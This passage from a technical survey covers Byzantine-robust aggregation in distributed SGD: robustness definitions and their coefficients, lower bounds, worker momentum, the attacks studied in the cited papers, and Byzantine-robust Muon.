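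In general, the two means are ½√δ · ρ apart. The theorem in the 2021 paper gives the unavoidable squared error as δρ², but its proof supports a smaller constant, because an output halfway between the two means has a squared error of δρ²/16 in each case.

The example depends on rare but large honest messages. For normal noise, the unavoidable error is proportional to δ instead of √δ, so the definition allows more error than necessary.

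### Centred clipping

Most of the rules in use in 2021 had no proof that they met the new definition, so Karimireddy and colleagues designed one that did. The server starts from a guess v, normally the output of the previous round. It measures how far each message lies from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and adds the average of the results to v:

v′ = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖vᵢ − v‖).

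Suppose the five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1000, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5. Their differences from v are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 999, and the server shortens the last to 0.5. The average is then 0.14, so the output is 1.14, compared with an honest mean of 1.05. If the server repeats the step from each new guess, the output approaches 1.175. On a single coordinate, the limit is Huber's capped estimator with a cap of τ.

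A smaller radius τ limits the corrupted workers, who can move the output by at most δτ in one step. But it also shortens honest messages, which adds a bias of order ρ²/τ. The two errors balance when τ is about ρ/√δ. Each is then about √δ · ρ, so the squared error is of order δρ², as the definition requires.

For δ up to 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l steps

E‖v_l − v̄‖² ≤ (9.7δ)^l · 3 · E‖v₀ − v̄‖² + 4000 · δρ².

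The first term is the remaining error from the starting guess. Each step reduces it about tenfold at 1% corruption, but by only 3% at 10%. The second term gives c = 4000, which is too large for the bound to be numerically useful. At 10% corruption, the bound allows an output 20ρ from the honest mean, or about 28σ. An honest message picked at random has a squared error of about ρ²/2, and the guaranteed error is smaller only if fewer than one worker in 8000 is corrupted. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

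The proof covers a slightly different procedure from the one they recommend. The procedure in the proof splits the messages at random into two groups, uses the larger group to find a good starting point, and takes one final step with the smaller group. They believe the simpler version has a similar guarantee. The server also needs to know ρ to choose the radius τ. In experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stable across radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000, which makes this look like less of a problem.

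### Later definitions

The spread of honest messages changes during training, while the corrupted fraction usually stays fixed. The published version of the bucketing paper therefore keeps the inequality but requires the rule to work without ρ as an input. Karimireddy and colleagues call this *agnostic* robust aggregation and prove that the geometric median and Krum satisfy it if the server first averages the messages in small random groups.

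*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* removed the probabilities in 2022. Let S be any set of n − f of the n messages, and v̄_S its average. A rule is an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule if, for every list of messages and every such set,

‖A − v̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (the largest distance between two messages in S).

The server doesn't know which messages are honest, so the bound has to hold for every set that might be the honest one. An aggregation rule can be checked against the bound by hand, without assumptions about the noise or the course of training. The 2022 paper left out centred clipping because that method requires σ and a starting guess with a known error.

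The largest distance is a poor measure of spread, because one unusual honest worker raises it for everybody. Among 20 normally distributed values, it is about 3.7σ on average, and it keeps growing with the number of workers. *Fixing by Mixing* replaced it in 2023 with the variance. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every list and every set S of n − f messages,

‖A − v̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄_S‖², summed over the messages in S.

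| Definition | Limit on the error | Which honest set | Average over noise | What the server knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (δmax, c)-robust, 2021 | cδρ² (squared) | the actual one | yes | δ and ρ |
| Agnostic, 2022 | cδρ² (squared) | the actual one | yes | δ |
| (f, λ)-resilient averaging, 2022 | λ × largest distance in S | every set of n − f | no | f |
| (f, κ)-robust, 2023 | κ × variance of S (squared) | every set of n − f | no | f |

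All four assume that the server is given the correct number of corrupted workers. The last two limit the error in every round, whereas a limit on the average error allows large errors in some rounds if the errors in others are small enough.

(f, κ)-robustness implies the other definitions. The variance of a set is half the average squared distance between its members, counting each member's zero distance to itself, so it is at most half the largest squared distance. An (f, κ)-robust rule is therefore an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule with λ = √(κ/2). Averaging the same identity over the noise gives the agnostic definition with c = κ/(2δ).

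The reverse step gives a weaker guarantee as the number of honest workers grows. The largest squared distance in S can be up to 2(n − f) times the variance, so a rule with coefficient λ is only guaranteed to be (f, κ)-robust with κ = 2(n − f)λ², which is 40λ² for 20 honest workers.

Because c = κ/(2δ), a fixed κ is also not enough for the 2021 definition. As the corrupted fraction δ falls, κ has to fall with it or c grows without limit. Suppose 500 honest workers send +1, 500 send −1, and a single corrupted worker sends +1. The median and Krum return +1 because the corrupted worker breaks the tie. Their squared error equals the honest variance, although only one worker in 1001 is corrupted. To allow for this error, c would have to be at least 250.

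Unlike the largest distance, variance adds up over coordinates, as squared error does, so a rule that treats each coordinate separately has the same κ for a billion parameters as for one. The 2022 analysis lacked this property. With 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted, and a large model, it gave the coordinate-wise median a coefficient λ of 5.6. The 2023 value of κ lowers this to 1.9.

### Why κ cannot be zero

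No rule can be (f, κ)-robust with κ below f/(n − 2f). The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* uses only a list of zeros and ones. For example, 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted, could send 20 zeros and 5 ones.

If the 20 zeros are the honest messages, their variance is zero and the rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest workers could also be the five who sent 1 and fifteen of those who sent 0, with mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875. The server receives the same list in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.0625. That is one third of the variance, equal to f/(n − 2f) = 5/15.

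For general n and f, the honest mean in the second case is f/(n − f) and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

The corrupted workers in this example send the same value as most honest workers, so they do not look suspicious. The error arises because the server has to treat an honest minority as possible attackers.

### The smallest coefficient for each rule

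If a rule is (f, κ)-robust, it is also (f, κ′)-robust for every larger κ′. A published κ therefore depends on how good the proof is as well as on the rule, and comparing two published values can amount to comparing two proofs. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues proposed using the smallest κ that works. They call it κ* and define it as the largest value, over all lists and all possible honest sets, of

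‖A − v̄_S‖² / (variance of S).

Any list gives a lower bound on κ*, and any proof of (f, κ)-robustness gives an upper bound. They derived better bounds for Krum and the first bounds for Multi-Krum.

With n = 25 workers, f = 5 of them corrupted, Krum can do badly when it receives 13 zeros and 12 ones. Suppose the honest workers sent all the ones and eight of the zeros, so their mean is 0.6 and their variance is 0.24. The five corrupted workers' zeros create a narrow majority, so Krum returns 0. Its squared error is 0.36, which is 1.5 times the honest variance. The upper bound on this ratio is (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), or about 7.8.

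A different list causes problems for Multi-Krum when it averages the 20 messages with the best scores. Five honest workers send −1, fifteen send 0, and the five corrupted workers send 0.99. The corrupted messages are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so they score better, and the server keeps them and drops the −1s. It returns about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. As the corrupted value approaches 1, the squared error approaches 1.33 times the honest variance.

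The proved upper bound for Multi-Krum with these numbers is 4.4. It improves on the bound for Krum only if the server averages at least 13 messages. When very few workers are corrupted, this threshold is about 17% of n.

Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the other classical rules. For the trimmed mean, a short argument shows that κ* is exactly f/(n − 2f), so no rule has a smaller coefficient. In each coordinate, adding f corrupted values to the honest ones cannot raise the k-th smallest value. The n − 2f values that survive trimming are therefore no larger than the n − 2f largest honest values, compared one by one when both are sorted, and the output is at most the average of those honest values. The average of the largest n − 2f out of n − f numbers can exceed the average of all of them by at most √(f/(n − 2f)) standard deviations. The same reasoning bounds the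 error from below, and summing over coordinates extends the result to vectors.

A similar count gives κ* for the median. With 25 workers and 5 corrupted, the median is at most the 13th smallest of the 20 honest values, so at least eight honest values are that large or larger. Eight out of 20 values can all exceed the average by at most √(12/8) standard deviations. A list of 13 zeros and 12 ones reaches this limit when five of the zeros are corrupted, so κ* is the square of that ratio, 1.5.

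The table lists the coefficients for 25 workers with 5 corrupted. The last column gives their square roots, which are distances in units of the honest standard deviation.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | Worst-case distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58σ |
| Multi-Krum, best 20 | 1.33 | 4.4 | between 1.15σ and 2.1σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.22σ |
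| Geometric median | 1.5 | 7.1 | between 1.22σ and 2.7σ |
| Krum | 1.5 | 7.8 | between 1.22σ and 2.8σ |

Earlier published bounds for the first and third rows were much looser. *Fixing by Mixing* gives 2.7 for the trimmed mean and 7.1 for the median.

With κ* = f/(n − 2f), the trimmed mean also satisfies the 2021 definition of Karimireddy and colleagues, with c = 1/(2(1 − 2δ)). At 10% corruption, c is 0.63, compared with 4000 for centred clipping. The trimmed mean needs neither ρ nor a starting guess, but the server must trim exactly f values at each end.

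A rule with a small κ* is not necessarily the best in practice. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy to its worst attack than Multi-Krum did. *Fixing by Mixing* also found that the trimmed mean trained much better models when each message was first averaged with its nearest neighbours, although that step cannot lower a coefficient that is already the smallest possible. The paper explains that κ describes the worst list of messages, and that an average-case analysis might capture the improvement.

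### The price of an attacker

These definitions limit the attacker's influence in proportion to the honest noise, but they don't remove it. The table shows the smallest limit that any rule can guarantee for all kinds of noise, next to the worst-case bias that remains when the noise is known to be normal. The last column is for one parameter and many workers.

| Corrupted fraction | Smallest possible κ | Distance allowed | Normal noise only |
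|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.10σ | 0.01σ |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.35σ | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.58σ | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87σ | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.41σ | 0.97σ |
| 49% | 24.5 | 4.95σ | 2.06σ |

In a model with many parameters, σ² is the total noise across all of them, so some stricter definitions use the largest variance in any single direction instead.

In the main experiment of Baruch and colleagues, Krum's squared error under their attack was about 1.0 times the honest variance, well below the worst case of 1.56 listed for Krum with 10 of 51 workers corrupted. Krum's guarantee therefore held in every round, even though the attack ruined its accuracy.

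The earlier example loss, F(x) = ½‖x‖², shows how this bias affects training. Suppose the attacker keeps the expected output at x + b instead of the true gradient x, where b is constant. The model then drifts towards −b, where the expected output is zero, and settles around it. If the rule allows a bias of 0.58σ, the model can settle around a point 0.58σ from the optimum, and more rounds do not bring it closer.

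### When the bound settles the direction

An (f, κ)-robust rule does meet the direction condition if the gradient is long enough. Its expected output lies within √κ · σ of g, because the squared length of A − v̄ is at most κ times the honest variance, which on average is no more than σ². As with any guarantee of nearness, the direction is then right whenever

‖g‖ > √κ · σ.

Bareilles and colleagues write that (f, κ)-robustness implies the 2017 angle condition, but it does so only if the gradient also meets the variance-to-norm condition with √κ in place of η(n, f). This requirement has become much weaker. For 25 workers with 5 corrupted, the original theorem for Krum requires a gradient longer than 11.3σ. The 2026 bound for Krum requires 2.8σ, and the bounds for the median and the trimmed mean require 1.22σ and 0.58σ. The guarantee for centred clipping is worse than all of these. With its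 constant c = 4000, it ensures the right direction only for gradients longer than 28σ, even at 10% corruption.

Real training may not meet even the weakest of these requirements. With 18 workers and 5 corrupted, κ for the trimmed mean is 0.625, so the noise can be at most 1.26 times as long as the gradient. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis measured a ratio above 1.3 even at their largest batch size.

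Below the threshold √κ · σ, the bound does not constrain the direction. For the trimmed mean, this is a real limitation rather than a weakness of the proof. Suppose a large number of workers send −1, 0 and 1 in the proportions 20%, 60% and 20%, and 20% of all workers are corrupted. If the corrupted workers sent the −1s, then a quarter of the honest workers sent 1 and the rest sent 0, so the true gradient is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. If the corrupted workers sent the 1s, then a quarter of the honest workers sent −1 and the true gradient is −0.25.

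The server receives the same list in both cases, so it has to return the same output. Unless that output is zero, it points the wrong way in one of them. The gradient here has length 0.58σ, which is exactly the threshold for the trimmed mean. A similar pair of cases exists for every shorter gradient, so no rule can have a better threshold if the server has no information about the honest noise beyond its variance.

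An (f, κ)-robust rule keeps the right direction all the way to the optimum if σ stays below ‖g‖/√κ. This can happen in a model that fits every training example exactly, because the noise can shrink along with the gradient. If σ does not stay below that bound, the model eventually reaches a region where the gradient is shorter than √κ · σ. The server cannot lower κ below f/(n − 2f), so once its rule reaches that floor, the server can shrink the region only by reducing σ.

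## Why rules without memory fail, and what worker momentum does, 2021–2026

An honest worker's noise changes from round to round, while an attacker can push the same way every time. A rule that uses only the current round's messages cannot detect this difference. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* tested how much of the harm comes from repetition, using Baruch and colleagues' attack, which shifts every coordinate by a small multiple of its standard deviation and normally defeats the trimmed mean. When the corrupted workers reversed the shift every second round, each message was as far from the honest mean as before, but the errors cancelled across rounds and the model trained normally.

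The attackers can keep the shift in a similar direction from round to round without planning, because they build it from the standard deviations of honest messages, which change slowly during training. In a CIFAR-10 run, the average cosine similarity between the shifts of successive rounds was 0.94, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

### The relabelling theorem

In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that permutation-invariant methods cannot recover from such repeated pushes. A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the messages in every round are shuffled, so that the server no longer knows which worker sent which. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this property, as does any other method that uses only the current round. Some methods with memory have it too, because a server can average its own past outputs, or start centred clipping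 from the previous output, without linking a message to the same worker's earlier ones.

The theorem concerns strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least μ in every direction. For any permutation-invariant method there is a problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount of order

δσ²/μ,

however long training runs, provided there are enough workers. Near the minimum, this excess corresponds to a gradient with a length of order √δ · σ. That is the same order as the error that no rule can avoid in a single round, so thousands of further rounds gain nothing.

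The proof extends the earlier example of rare but large honest messages to many rounds, again using two cases that the server cannot tell apart. One instance has μ = 1, σ = 1 and 1000 workers, up to 120 of them corrupted.

- *All honest.* The loss is F(x) = ½x² − 0.141x, with its minimum at 0.141. Each worker's gradient is x − 7.07 with probability 2% and x otherwise. This is correct on average and has a variance just under 1.
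- *Under attack.* The loss is F(x) = ½x², with its minimum at 0. The 880 honest workers have no noise and always send x. In each round the corrupted workers draw a random number with the same distribution as the count of rare messages in the all-honest case. That many of them send x − 7.07 and the others send x.

In both cases, the server receives about 20 messages of x − 7.07 and about 980 of x. The corrupted workers can make the two cases match unless a round needs more than 120 rare messages, which is so unlikely that the proof covers about four trillion rounds. The lists therefore match every round, and the model moves identically in both cases. Wherever it ends up, it is at least 0.07 from one of the two minima.

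In general the minima are √(δ/6) · σ/μ apart, and a model halfway between them has an excess loss of δσ²/(48μ) in each case. The minima are further apart when the loss is flatter, meaning μ is smaller.

A server that records which worker sent each message can easily tell the two cases apart. After 100 rounds in the all-honest case, each of the 1000 workers has sent about two rare messages. Under attack, 880 workers have sent none and the other 120 have sent about 17 each.

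Worker momentum only works if the same workers stay corrupted. If an attacker could take over a new random set of workers in each round, past updates would not help identify the corrupted ones, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound would then apply to every algorithm. Memoryless rules allow the corrupted set to change, so their guarantees are broader in that respect.

### Adding up each worker's messages

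In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), the server uses worker identities to keep a running sum of each worker's gradients. In every round it looks for a worker whose sum lies close to the sums of more than half of all workers, removes every worker whose sum is too far from that one, and takes the plain average of the remaining workers' gradients.

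This works because honest noise partly cancels in a sum, so that it grows only in proportion to √t after t rounds, while a steady push grows in proportion to t. Suppose the corrupted workers send the honest mean plus a shift of 0.3σ. In one round, a corrupted message is about 1.04σ from an honest one, while two honest messages are about 1.41σ apart, so the corrupted workers look more typical than the honest ones. After t rounds the distances between the sums are

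- honest to honest: √(2t) · σ
- corrupted to honest: √(t + 0.09t²) · σ.

The two are equal after 11 rounds. After 100 rounds they are 14σ and 32σ, a ratio of 2.2.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured nearly this ratio when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them corrupted and shifting by 0.3 standard deviations. At round 100, the honest workers' sums were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while the corrupted workers' sums were at least 12.5 from any honest worker's. The server had removed all four corrupted workers by round 150. The table shows the resulting test accuracy alongside that of three memoryless rules. Training on the honest workers alone reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

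| Method | CIFAR-10, small shift | CIFAR-10, −0.6 × gradient | CIFAR-100, small shift | CIFAR-100, −0.6 × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sums | 92.0% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 59.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 21.4% | 21.4% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Geometric median | 22.0% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Krum (3 corrupted) | 22.4% | 28.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

The attack in the "−0.6 × gradient" columns was designed against the running sums. The corrupted workers send the gradient reversed and scaled down just enough to stay below the removal threshold. The server caught none of them, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about eight points. At a factor of 0.7, the server caught some of them in every CIFAR-10 run, and accuracy there recovered to 91.2%. On CIFAR-100, it caught one attacker in one of three runs and none in the other two, and accuracy stayed at 59.8%.

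How long the server keeps adding up messages also matters. An earlier method for convex losses, from 2018, summed messages over the whole run, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues found an attack on it. Four of ten workers multiplied their gradients by −5 for five epochs (passes through the training data) and behaved honestly the rest of the time. Over the whole run, their total deviation was no larger than an honest worker's could be, so the method kept them. When the attack began in the first 75 epochs, the model diverged within one epoch. The newer method therefore restarts its sums every few epochs. It can also readmit all workers at each restart, so a worker with a temporary fault can return, and the method tolerates attackers who change identities at most once per period.

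### Worker momentum

Removing workers is risky if the server misjudges one. Worker momentum uses the same difference between noise and push without accusing anyone. Each honest worker i keeps a vector mᵢ, and a round goes as follows:

1. The server sends out the model x.
2. Each honest worker computes a mini-batch gradient gᵢ and updates mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ, where β is between 0 and 1.
3. Honest workers send mᵢ instead of gᵢ. Corrupted workers send whatever they like.
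4. The server applies a robust rule to the messages and moves the model: x ← x − γ · A(m₁, …, mₙ).

Engineers have long used momentum to speed up training, but usually the server applies it after merging the messages. This keeps the method permutation-invariant, so the relabelling theorem still applies. If each worker averages its own gradients before sending them, the method is no longer permutation-invariant, because shuffling the raw gradients among workers changes every worker's average. In the example with 1000 workers and x = 0, the averages all settle around −0.14 when every worker is honest, but 880 of them are exactly zero under attack.

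The message mᵢ is a weighted average in which the gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. The noise in different rounds is independent, so the variances add up with squared weights:

(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · σ² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · σ².

At β = 0.9, momentum leaves 5.3% of the variance, which reduces the typical distance to 23% of σ. The next table gives other values of β, the batch size that would reduce the noise equally, and the average age of the gradients in a message. The last column applies the trimmed mean's guarantee for 25 workers with 5 corrupted, which limits the distance from the honest mean to 0.58 times the honest spread.

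| β | Noise left | Equivalent batch size | Average age of the gradients | Trimmed mean's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | × 1 | 0 rounds | 0.58σ |
| 0.9 | 23% | × 19 | 9 rounds | 0.13σ |
| 0.99 | 7% | × 199 | 99 rounds | 0.04σ |
| 0.999 | 2% | × 1999 | 999 rounds | 0.01σ |

The 2019 noise measurements in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* implied that meeting Multi-Krum's original condition would require a batch about 240 times as large as 256. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 reduces the noise nearly as much as that larger batch would, without computing more gradients.

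If a corrupted worker adds the same vector b to its gradient in every round, its message contains all of b, because the weights in the average sum to one. Averaging shrinks the honest noise, however, so a shift of σ, which is as large as a typical honest deviation without momentum, is 14 times as large as one at β = 0.99. To stay hidden, the attacker has to reduce the shift to 7% of its former size, which also reduces the damage per round.

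Momentum helps the server because it brings honest messages closer together in any one round. It does not reduce the total noise that reaches the model. Each gradient still counts in full, but its effect is spread over many rounds, so the model fluctuates about as much as it would without momentum.

### The cost of old gradients

An average of past gradients belongs to models that the server has since moved away from. Let L be the smoothness constant, meaning that moving the model by a distance D changes the gradient by at most L · D. The model moves by about γ‖A‖ per round, and the gradients in a message are on average β/(1 − β) rounds old. The honest average can therefore be off by up to

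Lγ‖A‖ · β/(1 − β).

With L = 1, γ = 0.01 and β = 0.99, this is almost as large as the output A. On the loss F(x) = ½x², a model trained with these settings overshoots the minimum and swings back several times before it settles.

The learning rate γ therefore has to shrink as β approaches 1. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lγ, which keeps the error from old gradients below about an eighth of the output's length. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* describes the same trade-off with two quantities. The "drift" is how far an honest worker's average lies from the honest mean, and the "deviation" is how far the honest mean lies from the current gradient. Raising β lowers the drift but raises the deviation. The usual convergence proof tracks only the loss, so the 2022 paper's proof tracks the loss plus a term for the deviation.

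### Convergence rates

With worker momentum and a rule that meets the 2021 definition of robustness, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) ).

This bound goes to zero as T grows, so there is no error floor, and the theorem does not require the gradient to be large compared with the noise. Attacks still increase the number of rounds needed. With the trimmed mean's constant c = 0.83 and 5 of 25 workers corrupted, the bracket is 1/n + cδ = 0.21 instead of 0.04, so reaching the same bound takes about five times as many rounds. With centred clipping's constant of 4000 and 2 of 20 workers corrupted, it would take about 8000 times as many.

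The term δ does not shrink as workers are added, and Karimireddy and colleagues say this is unavoidable. Allen-Zhu and colleagues have δ² instead. With many workers and 1% corruption, that means a hundredth as many rounds. But they assume that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one, or at least that large deviations are extremely rare. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this assumption is unrealistic and that its strict version excludes even normally distributed noise. Assumptions about the noise made the same difference in the earlier results on estimating a mean.

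In 2022 *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* extended the guarantee from centred clipping, whose proof covered only about 10% corruption, to six rules and any f < n/2. Its bound is of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) ),

where λ is the rule's coefficient relative to the largest distance between honest messages. For minimum-diameter averaging, λ is 2f/(n − f). With 20% of workers corrupted, the attack term λ²(n − f) is 5 for 25 workers and 20 for 100, so the bound gets worse as workers join. Later bounds that use the variance avoid this.

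In momentum-based variance reduction, a worker computes the gradient of its current batch at both the new model and the previous one. The difference estimates how much the gradient has changed, and the worker adds it to its old average to update that average. This requires computing two gradients per round and needs smoother noise than plain momentum does, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared gradient then falls with the number of rounds T as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reducing it tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of 100 times.

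Two well-known methods rely on each worker having a finite data set. In Byrd-SAGA, a worker stores the last gradient it computed for each training example and uses the stored gradients to correct new ones, and the server takes the geometric median of the corrected gradients. Storing one gradient per example is impractical for a large model. In Byz-VR-MARINA, workers occasionally compute a gradient over all their data and otherwise send only estimated changes in the gradient.

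### The noise floor in 2026

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed training with and without worker momentum for any rule that keeps its squared error within κ times the honest variance. When all workers draw from the same data, their bounds on the average squared gradient after T rounds are of the following order, where Δ₀ is the excess loss at the start:

- without momentum: (Δ₀ + σ²)/√T + κσ²
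- with momentum: (Δ₀ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T.

Without momentum, the term κσ² does not depend on the number of steps T, so it sets a floor on the error. With momentum, the term shrinks as T grows. Momentum therefore lowers the final error, but the convergence rate is still 1/√T. Differences between workers' data add a separate floor, which momentum does not remove.

The floor disappears only if β approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Ruan and colleagues ensure this by setting β = 1 − 32γL, with γ proportional to 1/√T. Fixing β at 0.99 for every run leaves a small floor, about 0.5% of the original κσ².

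Ruan and colleagues also prove that the floor is unavoidable without momentum, though in a more limited sense than the relabelling theorem. They construct a rule that meets the κ condition but adds an error of the permitted size in every round, always in a way that makes the model drift. This proves that nobody can derive a smaller floor from the κ condition alone. The median and Krum may still have smaller floors than their κ suggests, because they may behave better than the worst case. The relabelling theorem covers every memoryless rule, but its floor is of order δσ². For 25 workers with 5 corrupted, δ is 0.2 and the median's κ is 1.5, so the two floors differ by a factor of about seven, ignoring the constants in both proofs.

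Their experiments separated the effect of noise from that of differences in data. On MNIST with 17 honest workers, no attacker, similar data and batches of one image, training with robust rules did much worse than plain averaging when workers sent raw gradients, so the rules themselves caused the loss. With momentum, the robust rules nearly matched plain averaging. With batches of 64 and very different data, momentum made almost no difference. With 4 of the 17 workers corrupted, small batches and different data, momentum helped under each of three attacks, including that of Baruch and colleagues, but training still did worse than plain averaging over the honest workers.

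### Tests on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with 25 workers and 32 images per batch. They corrupted five workers, or eleven when the attack was inner-product manipulation. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under the attack of Baruch and colleagues. With momentum, accuracy improved for almost all combinations of rule and attack, and centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attacker.

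*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* (2022) tested 1,512 combinations of settings, with five runs of each. With worker momentum at β = 0.99 and five corrupted workers, its six rules reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under all four attacks. Robust rules without momentum still failed under some attacks, and one rule that does not meet the paper's definition did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum. At β = 0.99, centred clipping resisted the attack of Baruch and colleagues but did much worse when corrupted workers trained on wrong labels.

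### An attack that uses the server's memory

Centred clipping measures each message against the server's previous output. The designers expected attackers to place their messages near the current honest mean, some distance from that reference point. But the previous output is not secret. Any worker can calculate it from two successive models and the learning rate. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* built an attack on this, called relocated orthogonal perturbation:

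1. The corrupted workers mix the previous output with the honest mean, in the ratio 9 to 1.
2. They take a vector of ones, subtract the part of it that lies along this mixture, and scale the rest to length 1. The result is at a right angle to the mixture.
3. They add this vector to the previous output and all send the sum.

The attacker's message lies at distance 1 from the clipping centre. With a clipping radius of 1, the server does not shorten it. With a radius of 0.1, the server shortens it but keeps its direction, because clipping depends only on distance. The output then moves a little in the attacker's direction and becomes the centre for the next round.

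Momentum also helps this attacker. It makes the server's output change more slowly, so a vector at a right angle to that output stays nearly the same from round to round. In a CIFAR-10 run with β = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, the corrupted messages had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the previous output, while the honest mean had 0.3, so a server that checked angles against its previous output would have flagged the honest workers first.

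The tests used 25 workers with similar data, 5 of them corrupted. With β = 0.99, which Karimireddy and colleagues had recommended for centred clipping, the attack lowered accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 33%.) It lowered accuracy by only 5% to 7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. At this β, centred clipping with a radius of 1 still converged under the older attacks. The new attack also harmed training with the trimmed mean and the geometric median, although it was not designed for them.

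These results are consistent with the convergence theorem, which requires a learning rate matched to β and allows very many rounds. They show that a well-chosen steady push can still work when β is fixed at 0.99 and the learning rate is ordinary.

The paper also proposes a defence, sequential centred clipping. The server sorts workers by how closely their messages align with the previous output and forms small groups by picking at random from across the sorted list. It then clips the groups in turn, using each group's result as the centre for the next, so the attackers cannot predict the reference point. With β = 0.9, this restored accuracy to near the level without an attack. The paper reports a weakness against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, in which corrupted workers can end up spread over the sorted list, so several land in one group.

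### Byzantine-robust Muon

Most of these experiments use plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with other optimisers. Muon, a recent one, adjusts the averaged gradient for each weight matrix so that the step is equally strong in all the directions the matrix distinguishes, whatever the gradient's size. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines Muon with worker momentum. Workers send running averages of their gradients, and the server merges them with a robust rule before applying Muon's adjustment. Since the step has a fixed length, corrupted workers can affect only its direction.

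Their convergence theorem has the same noise factor as before, (1 − β)/(1 + β), and allows workers to have different data. The main tests used β = 0.9, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 23% of its original value. They trained a ResNet-18 network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds, with very different data on each worker and 5 of 25 workers corrupted. The server averaged the workers' messages in random pairs, then took the geometric median of those averages.

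Muon reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under an attack that adapted to the training. The next best optimiser, which uses only the sign of each coordinate, reached 41.3% under that attack. Muon's accuracy on the weakest class fell much further, from 72.4% to 25.1%. Stronger attacks reduced overall accuracy far more. In one, corrupted workers tested four candidate messages against the server's own rule before choosing, and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. With plain averaging, accuracy under the same attack was 10.0%, the level of random guessing.

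Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a set of simple short stories. The model predicts text one byte at a time. Under attack, Muon gave lower perplexity, meaning better predictions, than plain gradient steps, gradient steps of a fixed length, or a tuned version of AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. The model is tiny compared with current language models, but the result extends the evidence beyond image classifiers.

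Much of Muon's lead on images comes from faster learning rather than robustness. After 500 rounds without an attack, Muon reached 88.6% accuracy, while an optimiser that only fixes the length of each matrix's update reached 50.8%. For a fairer test, Malinovsky and colleagues started both optimisers from the same trained model and ran 200 more rounds. Without an attack, Muon reached 91.4% and the other optimiser 90.8%. Under an attack that reversed the gradient, they finished at 85.0% and 82.4%, so Muon lost about two points less. Under a second attack the difference was 0.8 points, within the range of chance.

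## Variance that momentum does not remove: differing data and privacy noise

Worker momentum works because mini-batch noise is fresh in every round and cancels over time. When each worker trains on its own data, as hospitals with different patients would, honest messages also differ in ways that persist across rounds. A worker that averages its gradients for long enough arrives at the gradient of its own loss, not the average gradient. If mini-batch noise and differing data each add 1 to the honest variance, momentum with β = 0.99 cuts the noise part to 0.005 and leaves the data part at 1. The typical distance of an honest message from the honest mean falls only from 1.41 to 1.00.

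Recording who sent what cannot solve this problem. In the 1000-worker example behind the relabelling theorem, the server could identify the corrupted workers because the same 120 kept sending the rare message. An honest worker with unusual data also keeps sending rare messages, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the server cannot separate the two cases. If G² is the variance of the honest workers' own gradients around their average, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of δG², however many gradients it computes.

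### Measuring how much the data differ

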